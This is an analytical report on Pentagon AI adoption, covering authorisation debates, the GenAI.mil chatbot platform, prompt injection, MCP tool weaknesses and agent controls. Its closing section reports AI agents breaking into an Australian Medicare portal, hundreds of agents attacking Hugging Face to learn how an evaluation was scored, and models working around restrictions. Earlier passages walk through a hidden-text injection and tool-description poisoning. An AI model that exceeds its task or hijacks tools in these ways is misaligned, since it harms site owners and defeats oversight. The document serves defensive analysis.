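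Stanton argues that AI has made minor flaws more dangerous. Defenders used to concentrate on critical vulnerabilities, but an attacker with AI can now chain together several that look insignificant. For example, one flaw might reveal the usernames on a server, another might allow unlimited guesses at a password, and a third might let any logged-in user read a settings file that contains an administrator's password. A scanner might rate all three as low or medium severity, but together they could give an outsider control of the server.

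An application with 200 flaws has about 7.9 million possible sequences of three flaws (200 × 199 × 198). Nearly all of them are useless to an attacker, but software can rule those out much faster than a person can. A team that repairs the 25 worst flaws and leaves the other 175 for next year is therefore taking a larger risk than it would have a few years ago.

Stanton also said that the number of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that have no patch yet, had grown tenfold. DefenseScoop does not give the period or source for this figure, so it is best read as a commander's impression of the trend.

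### The order to remove "blockers"

People who care about security also complain about slow approvals, partly because a patch can't help until it is approved to run. The Pentagon's leaders have gone much further than asking for quicker patches. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed an AI strategy memo for senior officials (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that the department must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of ...". He did not define "alignment", which AI researchers generally use to mean how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend.

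Hegseth listed authorisations to operate, testing and certification among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate. He created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. He also told the CDAO, the Pentagon's digital and AI office, to get suppliers' latest models into use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for future purchases.

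The board can't waive the federal law that requires agencies to run an information security programme based on NIST's standards. But much of what a project team has to do, such as completing particular forms, test stages and review steps, is required by department policy, which the board could presumably waive. The memo doesn't specify criteria for a waiver or whether the authorising official has to agree to it.

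The agency can meet the 30-day target if the host system is already authorised, because only the model and its connections would need testing. In that time, the agency would still have to repeat the tests for hijacking, hidden triggers and accuracy in the place of use, and some of those tests depend on data it may not have.

Hegseth ordered measurement of deployment speed, usage and effect on the mission, and said that future funding would depend mainly on the last two. The memo contains no comparable measure of security failures. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he promised "a wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress". An official in Chiulli's position in 2026 might reasonably wonder whether a blunt security memo would be treated as blocking progress.

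### The argument for speed

The simplest premise behind the push for faster approval is that rivals are advancing. When the Army announced that NGC2 was ready, its secretary, Dan Driscoll, said the biggest risk to national defence was moving too slowly. Carroll (2026) develops the argument most fully in *Outpaced*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. She credits Ukraine's ability to adapt under Russian cyberattack to the rapid adoption of commercial technology, with help from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir. But rivals who can build AI quickly can also break into networks quickly, and they would benefit from a system that shows everything to every user. CFR's *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* defends human oversight and accountability as guards against catastrophic risks. Competition is a reason to hurry,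 but officials need other grounds for deciding which checks to drop.

Carroll's most striking evidence that delay leads to deaths comes from a former intelligence officer, who believed that faulty software had led to civilian deaths while critical fixes sat "on the shelf waiting to go through the ATO process". This is one unnamed person's belief about an incident that the study doesn't identify. The account also concerns repairs to software already in use, so it is a good argument for approving patches within days but a much weaker one for fielding a new system that nobody has assessed. Carroll's point about incentives is stronger. An authorising official can be blamed for a breach but bears no responsibility for delay, so it is nearly always safer for the official to ask for another document.

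There is plenty of evidence that approvals repeat work. The Department of the Air Force alone has had more than two dozen authorising officials, who do not all use the same forms or procedures. In Carroll's hypothetical case of a drone swarm bought for several services, an Army official rejects the Air Force's assessment, partly because of its format, and the team has to build a new file. Repeating a code scan just to fill in a different template adds no protection. Some repetition is necessary, however, because a model that is safe in one office may be dangerous in another.

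NGC2 gives some support to the premise that flaws are easy to fix later, if most of its own did take only days or weeks to repair. But a patch doesn't remove an intruder who has already got in, or recover stolen plans or copied model weights. Without logs, nobody can check whether anyone got in. Carroll herself rejects a proposal from the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory body, to skip checks before authorisation, because financial penalties can't undo a leak from a system that nobody assessed.

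A strategy of fielding systems early and repairing them later needs more testers, because cheap fixes also depend on somebody finding the faults. Lawfare points out that military institutions work under incentives that weaken feedback. War on the Rocks reports that Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent test office roughly in half in May 2025, and that the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, in Defense News, reports that the office missed the deadline for a report Congress had requested on how the reorganisation affected testing, and had still not submitted it by May 2026.

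Kirkland (2026), in *Professor*, reports that Jessica Tillipman of George Washington University thinks the strategy will also put pressure on contractors to move fast. A wider objection from procurement law is that Hegseth's memo wrongly treats speed and oversight as a direct trade-off. Once a board can waive a check, the check becomes negotiable rather than a minimum standard. The memo also requires contracts to allow "any lawful use", which shifts the work of managing risk from the supplier to the government. Officials then have more to judge in each case, while retirements, buyouts and job cuts are shrinking their workforce.

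The board could answer much of this objection by recording every waiver, with its reasons and the name of the official who accepts the resulting risk.

### How long approval takes

The argument would be easier to settle if anybody knew how long approvals take. Carroll searched public and internal government repositories and found no baseline figures, either for the whole process or for any stage of it. The available numbers come from narrower sources:

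- A survey cited in a sponsored article in Defense One (2026) put traditional approvals at 12 to 18 months or longer. None of the federal IT decision-makers surveyed reported less than six months.
- A security firm's internal review of 20 projects, cited by Carroll, found that approvals took up to 36 months. More than half of the projects lost time waiting for login credentials or access to the right website.
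- GSA (2018), writing about one division of a civilian agency, reported a cut from more than six months to under one.

The sponsor of an article about slow approvals may well have something to sell, and the civilian example is old. The figures also depend on when counting starts. Suppose a company wins a contract on 1 January, learns what the official requires on 1 July, submits a complete file on 1 December and gets a signature on 1 March. The programme manager correctly counts 14 months from the contract award, the company eight from learning the requirements, and the official three from receiving the complete file.

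Carroll's interviews suggest that a newcomer loses much of the time before testing begins, looking for an official with the right authority and finding out what that official wants. There is no public directory of authorising officials. *The ATO Bottleneck* (Letteer and Sienkiewicz, 2026), co-written by a former authorising official for the Marine Corps, also argues that the delay is rarely the fault of a single party. If these accounts are right, waiving tests at the end would save less time than publishing the requirements at the start, and would weaken security more.

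### What the faster forms keep and drop

The Pentagon already has several ways to shorten approval without abandoning it.

| Form | What it keeps | What it drops | Weak point for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity: one official accepts another's assessment | The original tests and evidence | Repeat tests | The new users may have different data, tools or terrain |
| Continuous authorisation: an official approves how a team builds and monitors its software | Automated checks on each update, and live monitoring | A new signature for each routine update | A code scan cannot show that new weights perform worse |
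| Approved platform: a team builds on a computing service that the government has already assessed | Shared safeguards such as firewalls, login control and logs | Separate assessment of the shared parts | The application and its model still need their own tests |
| Delegation: a senior official passes some decisions down | A decision by a named person, closer to the users | Senior review of every detail | Junior staff may know the mission but not the model |

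The results of reciprocity have been disappointing so far. *Unpacking the Authority to Operate (ATO) Process* (Porchia and Finkenstadt, 2025) cites a 2023 GAO finding that the Pentagon had only partly put it in place. Officials often can't see that a reusable assessment exists, and they gain little by trusting a colleague's work. In the sponsored survey, even the organisations that said they used reciprocity reported no approvals in under six months.

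Carroll estimates that an approved platform can cover more than 80 per cent of the safeguards required for software designed to run on it, so a team facing 400 would have fewer than 80 left to meet. Those are likely to include most of the safeguards that concern the model.

Continuous authorisation suits software that changes every week, but it depends on continuous monitoring. This became a formal requirement in 2014, yet Carroll finds that agencies still rarely achieve it. Most officials instead grant authorisations lasting one to three years. Claims of an "ATO in a day" generally come from teams that had already spent heavily on automation and knew their authorising official. For a machine-learning system, the automated checks should also rerun the accuracy and hijacking tests on each new version and block any that falls below an agreed limit.

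Carroll would go further. For defined classes of system, one authorising official's approval would count across the department, provided that the system meets a published set of critical safeguards. AI red teams would then attack the approved systems continuously. She would exclude nuclear command systems, next-generation fighters and nuclear submarines. She acknowledges that collecting so much information about weaknesses in one place would create a target, and that the red teams would need limits so that they don't harm the systems they test.

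Stanton told the Washington conference that he would not allow an agent on his network unless its operators understood what it was doing, because the agent could change a setting and cut off an infantryman's radio in the middle of a fight.

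## GenAI.mil: chatbots and agents for the whole military workforce

By the time Stanton spoke, Pentagon staff had created hundreds of thousands of agents on GenAI.mil, a website that gives about three million service members, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial chatbots. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2026) counted over 1.6 million users and tens of millions of prompts in the platform's first six months.

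The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025 with one model, Google's Gemini for Government. Joint Base San Antonio reported that some staff doubted the site was genuine until posters and an email from Hegseth reassured them. Their caution was sensible, because a foreign intelligence service might set up a similar site to collect the work that people paste into it.

The platform grew quickly. James Mazol, a senior research official, said that roughly 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration began (quoted in Harper, 2026). DefenseScoop (2026) reported 1.2 million GenAI.mil users in April, and Kelley (2026) reported almost 1.7 million in early July. In September, Mazol said that 1.7 million people had used the platform, about half a million of them nearly every day, but Graham (2026) reported more than 2 million users in a single week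 that month. Mazol may have been repeating the summer total. On either figure, more than half the workforce has tried the platform.

On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT and Starshield AI's Grok to GenAI.mil. Anthropic's Claude is missing because of the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Work on the military version of ChatGPT had begun in February, and in June OpenAI expected to release it in early July. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) describes months of security testing. A former official told Nextgov that the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Pentagon's networks, builds the environment around a model while the NSA looks for ways for an attacker to get in or the model to get out. Officials from OpenAI and the Pentagon said they did not want to use the platform's models for combat.

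### What Impact Level 5 covers

The Pentagon approved all three chatbots for controlled unclassified information at Impact Level 5. Controlled unclassified information is material that is not secret but that a law or policy requires staff to protect, such as personnel files, maintenance records and some technical drawings. The impact level describes the cloud service that stores and processes it. DISA's *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide* sets out four levels:

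| Level | Information it allows |
|---|---|
| 2 | Material approved for public release, and some that needs only light protection |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information |
| 5 | Controlled unclassified information and unclassified national security systems |
| 6 | Classified information up to secret |

Level 5 is also limited to data rated no higher than moderate for confidentiality and integrity, according to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 5 (IL5)*. In the federal scheme, "moderate" means that a breach would do serious harm but not severe or catastrophic harm. The authorising official decides whether a given kind of data is within that limit.

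The approval gives staff good reason to trust the storage. OpenAI promises in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* that data stays inside the government environment and is not used to train the company's public or commercial models. An officer who uploads a maintenance schedule to ChatGPT Mil therefore takes a much smaller risk than one who uploads it to the ordinary website. DISA approves particular cloud services rather than companies, so the officer can't assume that other OpenAI products have the same protection.

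But an impact level does not assess the model, which can invent a regulation on a Level 5 server as easily as on any other. The approval also doesn't prevent a user from pasting in a secret paragraph, or a hostile document from changing the model's answer. It does not cover classified networks either. Mazol said the Pentagon plans to put the models on its secret and top-secret networks and into special access programmes, which restrict information even among people with top-secret clearance. Each move would need its own authorisation, and a successful attack there would do more damage.

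### Two hundred testers, 800 findings

To learn how often chatbots give staff bad answers, the Pentagon has to test them on the work staff do. It tried this on medical tasks before GenAI.mil existed. In January 2025 the CDAO announced the results of a crowdsourced red-team exercise it had run with the non-profit Humane Intelligence and the military's health agencies. More than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts tested three popular language models on two possible uses: summarising clinical notes and answering questions as a medical advice chatbot. They reported over 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases.

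The choice of testers was the best part of the design. A security specialist may know how to get round a model's refusals but not notice that a summary omits a patient's allergy. A military doctor probably would notice, and would know why it matters. Having many testers also helps, because people phrase the same question differently, and a model may answer one version well and another badly.

The total of 800 findings, about four per tester, is hard to interpret. The announcement didn't say how many conversations the testers held, so readers can't calculate how often a conversation produced a finding. The total also doesn't separate dangerous advice from clumsy wording, or show which of the three models did worst. The exercise was more useful as a source of test questions. The CDAO planned to turn the findings into benchmark datasets for judging future products, and staff could rerun those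 questions whenever a supplier updates a model.

### One planted document

The medical testers could trigger errors just by asking ordinary questions. Prompt injection lets an attacker who has no access to the chatbot make it malfunction for someone else.

Suppose an analyst at a logistics command has a folder of 40 supplier reports and wants a one-page summary of any shortages. An attacker has broken into one supplier's email account.

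1. The attacker writes a normal-looking report about spare parts and adds a sentence in white letters on the white page. It tells any AI system summarising the folder to report that engine parts are in good supply.
2. The supplier's report arrives as usual, and the analyst saves it with the others.
3. The analyst uploads the folder and asks for the summary.
4. The software joins several pieces of text into one long prompt: the developer's standing instructions, the analyst's request and the contents of all 40 reports. It usually discards the colour of the letters, so the hidden sentence now looks like every other sentence.
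5. The model produces a summary. If the attack works, the page says that engine parts are in good supply, although six of the reports describe a shortage.

The analyst did nothing wrong and may notice nothing, since the point of asking for a summary was to avoid reading 40 reports.

The attack is possible because of the way a language model produces text. The model divides the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and repeatedly calculates

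P(next token | all the tokens so far).

The right-hand side of that formula is one sequence, with no separate places for the analyst's request, which the model should follow, and the reports, which it should only describe. A developer can put markers around the reports, but the markers are more tokens in the same sequence. Training can make a model much less likely to follow instructions between such markers, but this is a learned tendency, like a detector's tendency to label tanks correctly, and it can fail on an input that the training did not cover.

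Older software had a similar weakness that programmers learned to remove. In an SQL injection attack, an attacker types a database command into a box meant for something else, such as a surname, and a badly written website runs the command. Programmers prevent this by sending the database the query first, with an empty slot for the surname. The database then treats whatever arrives in the slot as a surname, even if it looks like a command.

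A language model has no such slot. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that prompt injection may therefore never be completely eliminated. The NCSC published his article on 8 December 2025, the day before the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a trusted assistant that a stranger can talk into misusing its authority. His example is a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve it.

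His argument is about how today's models work and isn't a mathematical proof, so somebody might still design a model that handles instructions and data through separate channels. Until then, he advises builders to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit what those attacks can do. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, he thinks a language model may be the wrong tool.

Filters that look for known phrases help only a little, because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly. Limits outside the model are more dependable. David C points to designs by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich. In one arrangement of this kind, a model that sees only the user's request plans the work, and another model with no tools reads the documents. A planted sentence could still spoil the analyst's summary, but it couldn't make the system send an email.

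He also recommends that when a model reads text from somebody, its permissions should drop to that person's level, a rule that came out of an online discussion between two programmers. This would be a severe restriction in an intelligence agency, where a model reading a captured document could have no more access than the enemy who wrote it.

### Five hundred tries

Suppliers often describe their defences by the share of attacks that succeed. If each attack succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

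1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

An attack that works 1 per cent of the time has a chance of 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99 per cent, of succeeding at least once in 500 attempts. Reducing the success rate to 0.1 per cent lowers that chance to about 39 per cent, but an attacker who can make 4,600 attempts is back at 99 per cent, and sending each extra document takes very little effort.

The size of GenAI.mil increases the risk even if nobody targets a particular analyst. If staff enter 20 million prompts and one in 100,000 brings in a hostile document, that makes 200 attacks. If each has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding, there is about an 87 per cent chance that at least one works. Some of those documents could come from the open web. *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, 2025) presents Gemini's connection to Google Search as a way to reduce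 invented answers. The connection probably does reduce them, but it also brings pages written by strangers into the prompt.

Published success rates for prompt injection against 2026 models vary widely with the task. Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in February 2026 and since replaced by newer ones, described a coding test in which all 200 attempts failed. In another test, the model operated a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and 78.6 per cent of the attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. With the safeguards, 57.1 per cent had still succeeded by the 200th attempt.

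These results also show a limit of the formula, which assumes that attempts are independent. If they were, a success rate of 17.8 per cent per attempt would make at least one success in 200 attempts almost certain, but the actual figure was 78.6 per cent. This is probably because some situations are easy to attack and others resist nearly everything, so repeating an attack in a resistant one gains little. The formula therefore tends to overstate the chance that repeated attempts will succeed against a single target. It is more accurate for many different documents arriving at many different offices.

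The type of attack also affects the result. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 resisted every public attack but did less well against newly generated ones. An official who sees an attack success rate of zero should ask whether the testers used public attacks or generated new ones. The Pentagon's announcements of Gemini and ChatGPT on GenAI.mil give no success rate for either type.

A difficult attack may fail hundreds of times before it works, which gives defenders a chance to notice it. Many of the failures will leave traces, such as a refused search or an attempt to use a tool that the model doesn't have. David C recommends logging these because they may be the first sign that somebody is refining an attack, though the logs only help if someone reads them.

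### What tools add

So far, the worst result for the logistics analyst is a false summary. If the model can also search the command's files and send email, the attacker could use the planted sentence to instruct it to find the delivery schedule and send it to them.

Many agents use their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard format for messages between AI systems and other software. Anthropic released it in November 2024, and developers in many industries have adopted it. In a simple case, an analyst types a request, and the model responds by calling a file search tool. A program called the MCP client turns this call into an MCP message and sends it to an MCP server, which runs the search and returns the result. The model then uses the result to choose its next step.

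Each result is new text in the prompt, so every tool is another way in for planted instructions. It may also be a way out for data. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance issued in May, lists several weaknesses in how people have built and used the protocol:

- **Identity.** The protocol doesn't define how to tie a session to a particular person, and many systems have no login check at all.
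- **Approval.** A server that a user has already approved can often gain new abilities without asking again.
- **Logs.** The protocol leaves record-keeping to developers, many of whom keep few records or none.
- **Names.** Two tools from different sources can have the same name, and the client may run the wrong one.

Researchers have demonstrated such a weakness in an MCP tool for GitHub, a website where programmers store code. The tool had access to everything its user could reach, and a malicious tool could read a private project and publish its contents in a public one. The military equivalent would be an agent that copies a controlled document onto a public web page, using only permissions it was deliberately given.

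In a subtler demonstration, the user's AI client was connected to a trusted server for the messaging service WhatsApp and to a malicious server. The malicious server's tool was harmless when the user installed it. After the tool's second use, the server changed its description to include instructions that made the client hand over WhatsApp messages. A security officer who inspected the tool at installation would have found nothing wrong.

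The NSA recommends grouping tools by the sensitivity of the data they handle. A weather tool that uses public data, for example, should not share an agent with a tool that opens personnel files. Staff should run each tool in an isolated environment, allow outgoing connections only to approved addresses, and check each tool's output before passing it to the next. The agency also tells organisations to scan their networks for unapproved MCP servers, which a programmer can set up in an afternoon.

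These measures would greatly reduce the risk to the logistics analyst. If the agent could connect only to approved addresses, it could still follow the planted instruction and look up the delivery schedule. But it couldn't send the schedule to the attacker unless the attacker found an approved address that leads outside, such as a shared mailbox.

### Limits for agents

The most general official advice is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), from the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The NSA (2026) released it on 30 April and encouraged organisations in the defence sector to use it. It includes an invented case in which an organisation, to save time, gives a purchasing agent access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks these permissions only once. An attacker then breaks into a minor tool that the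 agent uses, and changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The logs look normal because the agent was allowed to do both.

The table applies four of the agencies' main recommendations to the logistics analyst.

| Control | How it would work in the analyst's office | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege: an agent gets only the access its task needs | The agent can read the 40 reports and nothing else | The summary may still be false |
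| Identity: each agent has its own credentials | Staff can tell the agent's actions from the analyst's and cut off the agent alone | A hijacked agent still has valid credentials |
| Approval: a person confirms risky actions | The analyst sees each email before the agent sends it | A busy analyst may approve without reading |
| Logging: staff record the agent's actions, where it can't alter them | An investigator can find the document that started the trouble | The damage may be done by then |

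Least privilege is the most valuable of these because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the attack. It is also inconvenient, because an agent that can read only one folder has to ask for permission when the answer is in another, and its owner will be tempted to give it access to the whole drive. Approval is easy to add but tends to weaken with use. A person who has approved 200 harmless emails is unlikely to read the next one closely, as with the officer who accepted Maven's suggestions one after another.

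The agencies also give an example in which permissions are too broad even without a hidden document. Somebody asks an update agent to install a security patch on every computer and, while it is at it, to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, and deletes the evidence of an intrusion. The agencies therefore advise keeping agents where they have no ability to write to logs. (Agents can also exceed their instructions when nobody is attacking them, as several incidents in 2026 showed.)

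The agencies that wrote the guidance, including the NSA, advise organisations to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Controlled unclassified information is sensitive by definition, so a strict reading of this advice would keep GenAI.mil's agents away from it, even though the platform was approved so that staff could use such information there.

The conflict may be smaller in practice. Many of the hundreds of thousands of agents are probably saved instructions with a few reference files attached. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) mentions filling in travel forms as a typical use of ChatGPT Mil. An agent that drafts a travel form for a person to check is low-risk on most readings. But the Pentagon's total doesn't separate these agents from ones that can send messages or change records. The people building them are also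 not all programmers. In July 2026 an Air Force captain from the CDAO was teaching sailors in Hawaii to build their own. The joint guidance recommends a register of agents with each one's owner, tools and permissions, which would show how many need closer attention.

### Spillage without an attacker

Staff can also leak information themselves. In January 2026 Politico reported that Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting director of CISA, had uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. CISA leads the defence of civilian government networks. The documents were unclassified but marked "for official use only". Automated security tools raised alerts, and officials at the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent, reviewed the possible damage. ChatGPT was blocked for most of the department's staff at the time, but CISA said that he had permission to use it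 and that his use was short and limited.

The case is a useful warning because the person ran a cybersecurity agency, so not knowing the rules is a poor explanation. The alerts worked, but an alert sent after an upload can't retrieve the file. DISA cites "for official use only" documents as an example of controlled unclassified information, so a platform approved for Level 5 could properly have held them.

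Pasting classified text into GenAI.mil would be the more serious mistake. The text would then sit on a system that isn't approved for it, possibly in several places: the chat history, an uploaded file, a shared project and the reference material of an agent that other people use. The Department of War describes files, projects and custom versions of ChatGPT as central features of ChatGPT Mil. These features make the tool more useful, but they also mean the security team has more places to search after a mistake.

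Users can break the rules without pasting in anything classified. A clerk might ask the chatbot to tidy up a list of cancelled leave, a fuel order and a request for cold-weather clothing. Each item is routine, but together they could reveal that a particular unit is about to leave for the Arctic. This is called aggregation. People have always been able to do it by hand, but finding and combining the pieces took time. A chatbot with access to a large shared drive can do it in seconds, and may do so when a user only asks for a summary of the week.

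Labels on the original documents don't solve this problem. If the fuel order and the leave list are both correctly marked unclassified, a filter that checks markings will let the combined answer through. The system would have to assess what the enemy could infer from the answer.

### Letting AI manage classification

The Pentagon now intends to use AI for some of that judgment. On 5 October 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered a pilot of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI tools that the Air Force developed. A small deployment should begin within six months. If it succeeds, ACME will become the single authoritative reference for original classification decisions, which are designated officials' initial decisions that information needs protection. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*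 (2026) describes the plan, based on Feinberg's memo.

There is a good case for changing the present system. Hundreds of officials make classification decisions with old software, and an Air Force notice from August describes outdated guides, high error rates and frequent over-classification. There is also a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. Over-classification is harmful because it can keep a warning from reaching an ally. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told DefenseScoop that automation could help with these problems, and that most information isn't sensitive enough for a mistake to matter much.

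Wallin worries that the software could make mistakes faster and that nobody would catch them. If ACME processed the whole backlog and marked 0.1 per cent of the pages too low, 140,000 pages would be available to people who shouldn't see them. Human reviewers might do worse, and the pilot ought to measure that by giving the same pages to the reviewers and the software. Software errors can also be more regular than human errors. A model that misjudges radar documents affects every office that uses it, rather than the single office an official's misjudgement would affect. Wallin also raises the risk of aggregation, since faster release gives an adversary more pieces of information to combine.

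Prompt injection could affect the pilot too, just as it could affect the recruiter's system that reads a CV and suggests an interview. An insider who wanted to smuggle out a secret report could hide a sentence in it saying that officials had already cleared it for release. The risk would be greater if ACME applied markings by itself than if it suggested them to a trained official, who could reject a wrong one. A sensible pilot would include documents with planted sentences and report how many of them changed the result. The Pentagon did not immediately tell DefenseScoop which models it would use or whether it had concerns about them.

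### Discipline and convenience

*The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (2026), an article by Michael Aaron Cody for Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that the greatest danger of GenAI.mil is its effect on people's habits. Conversational tools are built to be convenient, and people who use one every day stop thinking about what they type into it. Cody cites research in which users often disclosed more to conversational agents than to other people or to questionnaires. He also mentions players of the video game War Thunder, who have repeatedly posted restricted military documents on its forums to win arguments about vehicles. If a few people will do that for a game, some of a workforce of several million will eventually be careless with a tool their employer urges them to use.

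He doubts that training can prevent this. Staff may be careful in the first month and much less so after five years, and accrediting the servers does not change their habits. He also thinks that allies who share intelligence with the United States have reason to ask how well it will protect their information.

The usual reply is that staff without an approved chatbot will use an unapproved one. A sergeant who has to summarise a 60-page regulation by the afternoon has a strong reason to use a public chatbot on a phone, where the Pentagon can't see the upload, control its storage or delete the file. On GenAI.mil, the same upload stays in a government environment. A ban might therefore make leaks from private devices worse, even if it improved discipline on official computers.

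Gottumukkala's case only partly fits this argument. His preference for a public tool suggests that demand for chatbots is hard to suppress, but his department, the Department of Homeland Security, had an internal chatbot designed to keep documents on federal networks. An approved tool does little good if people think a public one is better or easier to reach. By that reasoning, adding ChatGPT to GenAI.mil was a security measure as well as a convenience, because it removed one reason to use public tools.

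Cody's evidence is also indirect. The research on disclosure isn't about soldiers using an official system, the War Thunder leaks involved no chatbot, and he acknowledges that the rollout has caused no catastrophic breach. Still, the reply doesn't answer his point about aggregation. Moving a million people from scattered public tools to one official platform reduces what outside companies receive, but it gathers the military's questions, files and unfinished plans in one place. An intruder there could learn a great deal about what the armed forces were preparing to do, even if every document was unclassified.

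The Pentagon could test much of this with records that its security staff probably already have. Network logs from before and after December 2025 would show whether uploads to public chatbots from official computers fell as GenAI.mil grew, though the logs would not cover private phones. Spillage reports per million prompts, tracked over several years, would show whether people become careless with practice. Security teams already send staff fake phishing emails to see who clicks. They could test agents in a similar way, by planting harmless documents that contain instructions in shared folders and counting how many agents follow them.

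## Agents that acted outside their instructions: the incidents of 2026

On 19 June 2026, an agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into an Australian government website while researching medical spending, without a planted document telling it to. The site publishes statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and belongs to Services Australia, the agency that runs the scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

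### Ninety-two days to the prime minister's office

The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of the site's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server.

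The direct damage seems to have been small. Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal* describes the portal's contents as non-sensitive statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or passwords, deleted anything or kept a way to get back in. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage".

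OpenAI's delay in reporting the breach caused more anger than the damage. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI told no one in the Australian government for another 29 days, until it emailed Services Australia on 10 September at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff there found the email in a routine check almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email.

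Albanese said it had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026). OpenAI apologised and agreed to send its chief strategy officer to a parliamentary inquiry (SBS News, *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites*, 2026). At the inquiry, the company admitted its initial responses "fell short" (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026).

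The incident strengthened the case for an AI safety law in 2027. The government set up a taskforce and commissioned the *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The review covers AI companies' reporting duties, criminal law and how Australian agencies pass warnings to one another. It is fair to include the agencies, since the government was responsible for nine days of the delay.

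### Hugging Face and American government websites

In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026). Their main aim seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored.

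Anthropic disclosed milder cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). Its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

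Google and Meta also reported that models had escaped from tests and entered real organisations' systems. Nobody has published a count of similar escapes over the summer, but according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026), many researchers at the AI companies think there may have been hundreds or even thousands.

### Neither a spy nor a disloyal clerk

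Security staff usually divide threats into outsiders, who have to get in, and insiders, who misuse access they already have. The Medicare agent was an outsider to Services Australia, where it had no account, but more like an insider to OpenAI, which had started it, supplied its computers and set its task. A tool that looks for stolen passwords or strange logins would have found nothing wrong at OpenAI. There was also no hostile government or criminal behind the agent to deter or arrest.

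AI systems also failed without an attacker before 2026. Slides by In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, cite an analysis of 169 AI incidents from 1988 to 2021, 95 per cent of which involved no attacker. But those incidents happened before today's agents existed, and the ones without an attacker include biased decisions and user errors, which rarely look like an intrusion.

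An agency's insider-threat staff are probably its nearest thing to specialists in this problem, though only some of their methods carry over.

| Point | Disloyal employee | Agent that exceeds its task | Does the insider defence carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Valid account, given for a job | Valid credentials, given for a task | Yes: limit access to what the work needs |
| Motive | Money, grievance, belief or blackmail | Finishing the task or scoring well | No: vetting looks for debts and foreign contacts |
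| Warning signs | Odd hours, files unrelated to the job | Repeated attempts after a refusal, files unrelated to the task | Yes, but staff need a new picture of normal behaviour |
| Deterrence | Fear of dismissal or prison | Nothing an agency can rely on | No |
| Speed | Often weeks or months | Possibly minutes | Partly: logs help, but monthly reviews are too slow |
| Numbers | Usually one person | Many copies with the same weakness | Partly: a second approver must not be another copy |
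| Investigation | Interviews and records | Records, and an explanation that may be wrong | Partly: rely on the records |
| Removal | Close the account | Revoke credentials and stop every copy | Yes |

The number of agents involved affects a defence that agencies value highly, the rule that two people must approve a dangerous action. The rule works because two employees are unlikely to be disloyal in the same way at the same time. Two agents built on the same model, however, might both treat a forbidden step as a sensible way to finish the job, and hundreds of agents took part in the Hugging Face incident. A person should therefore give the second approval for any action that could do serious harm.

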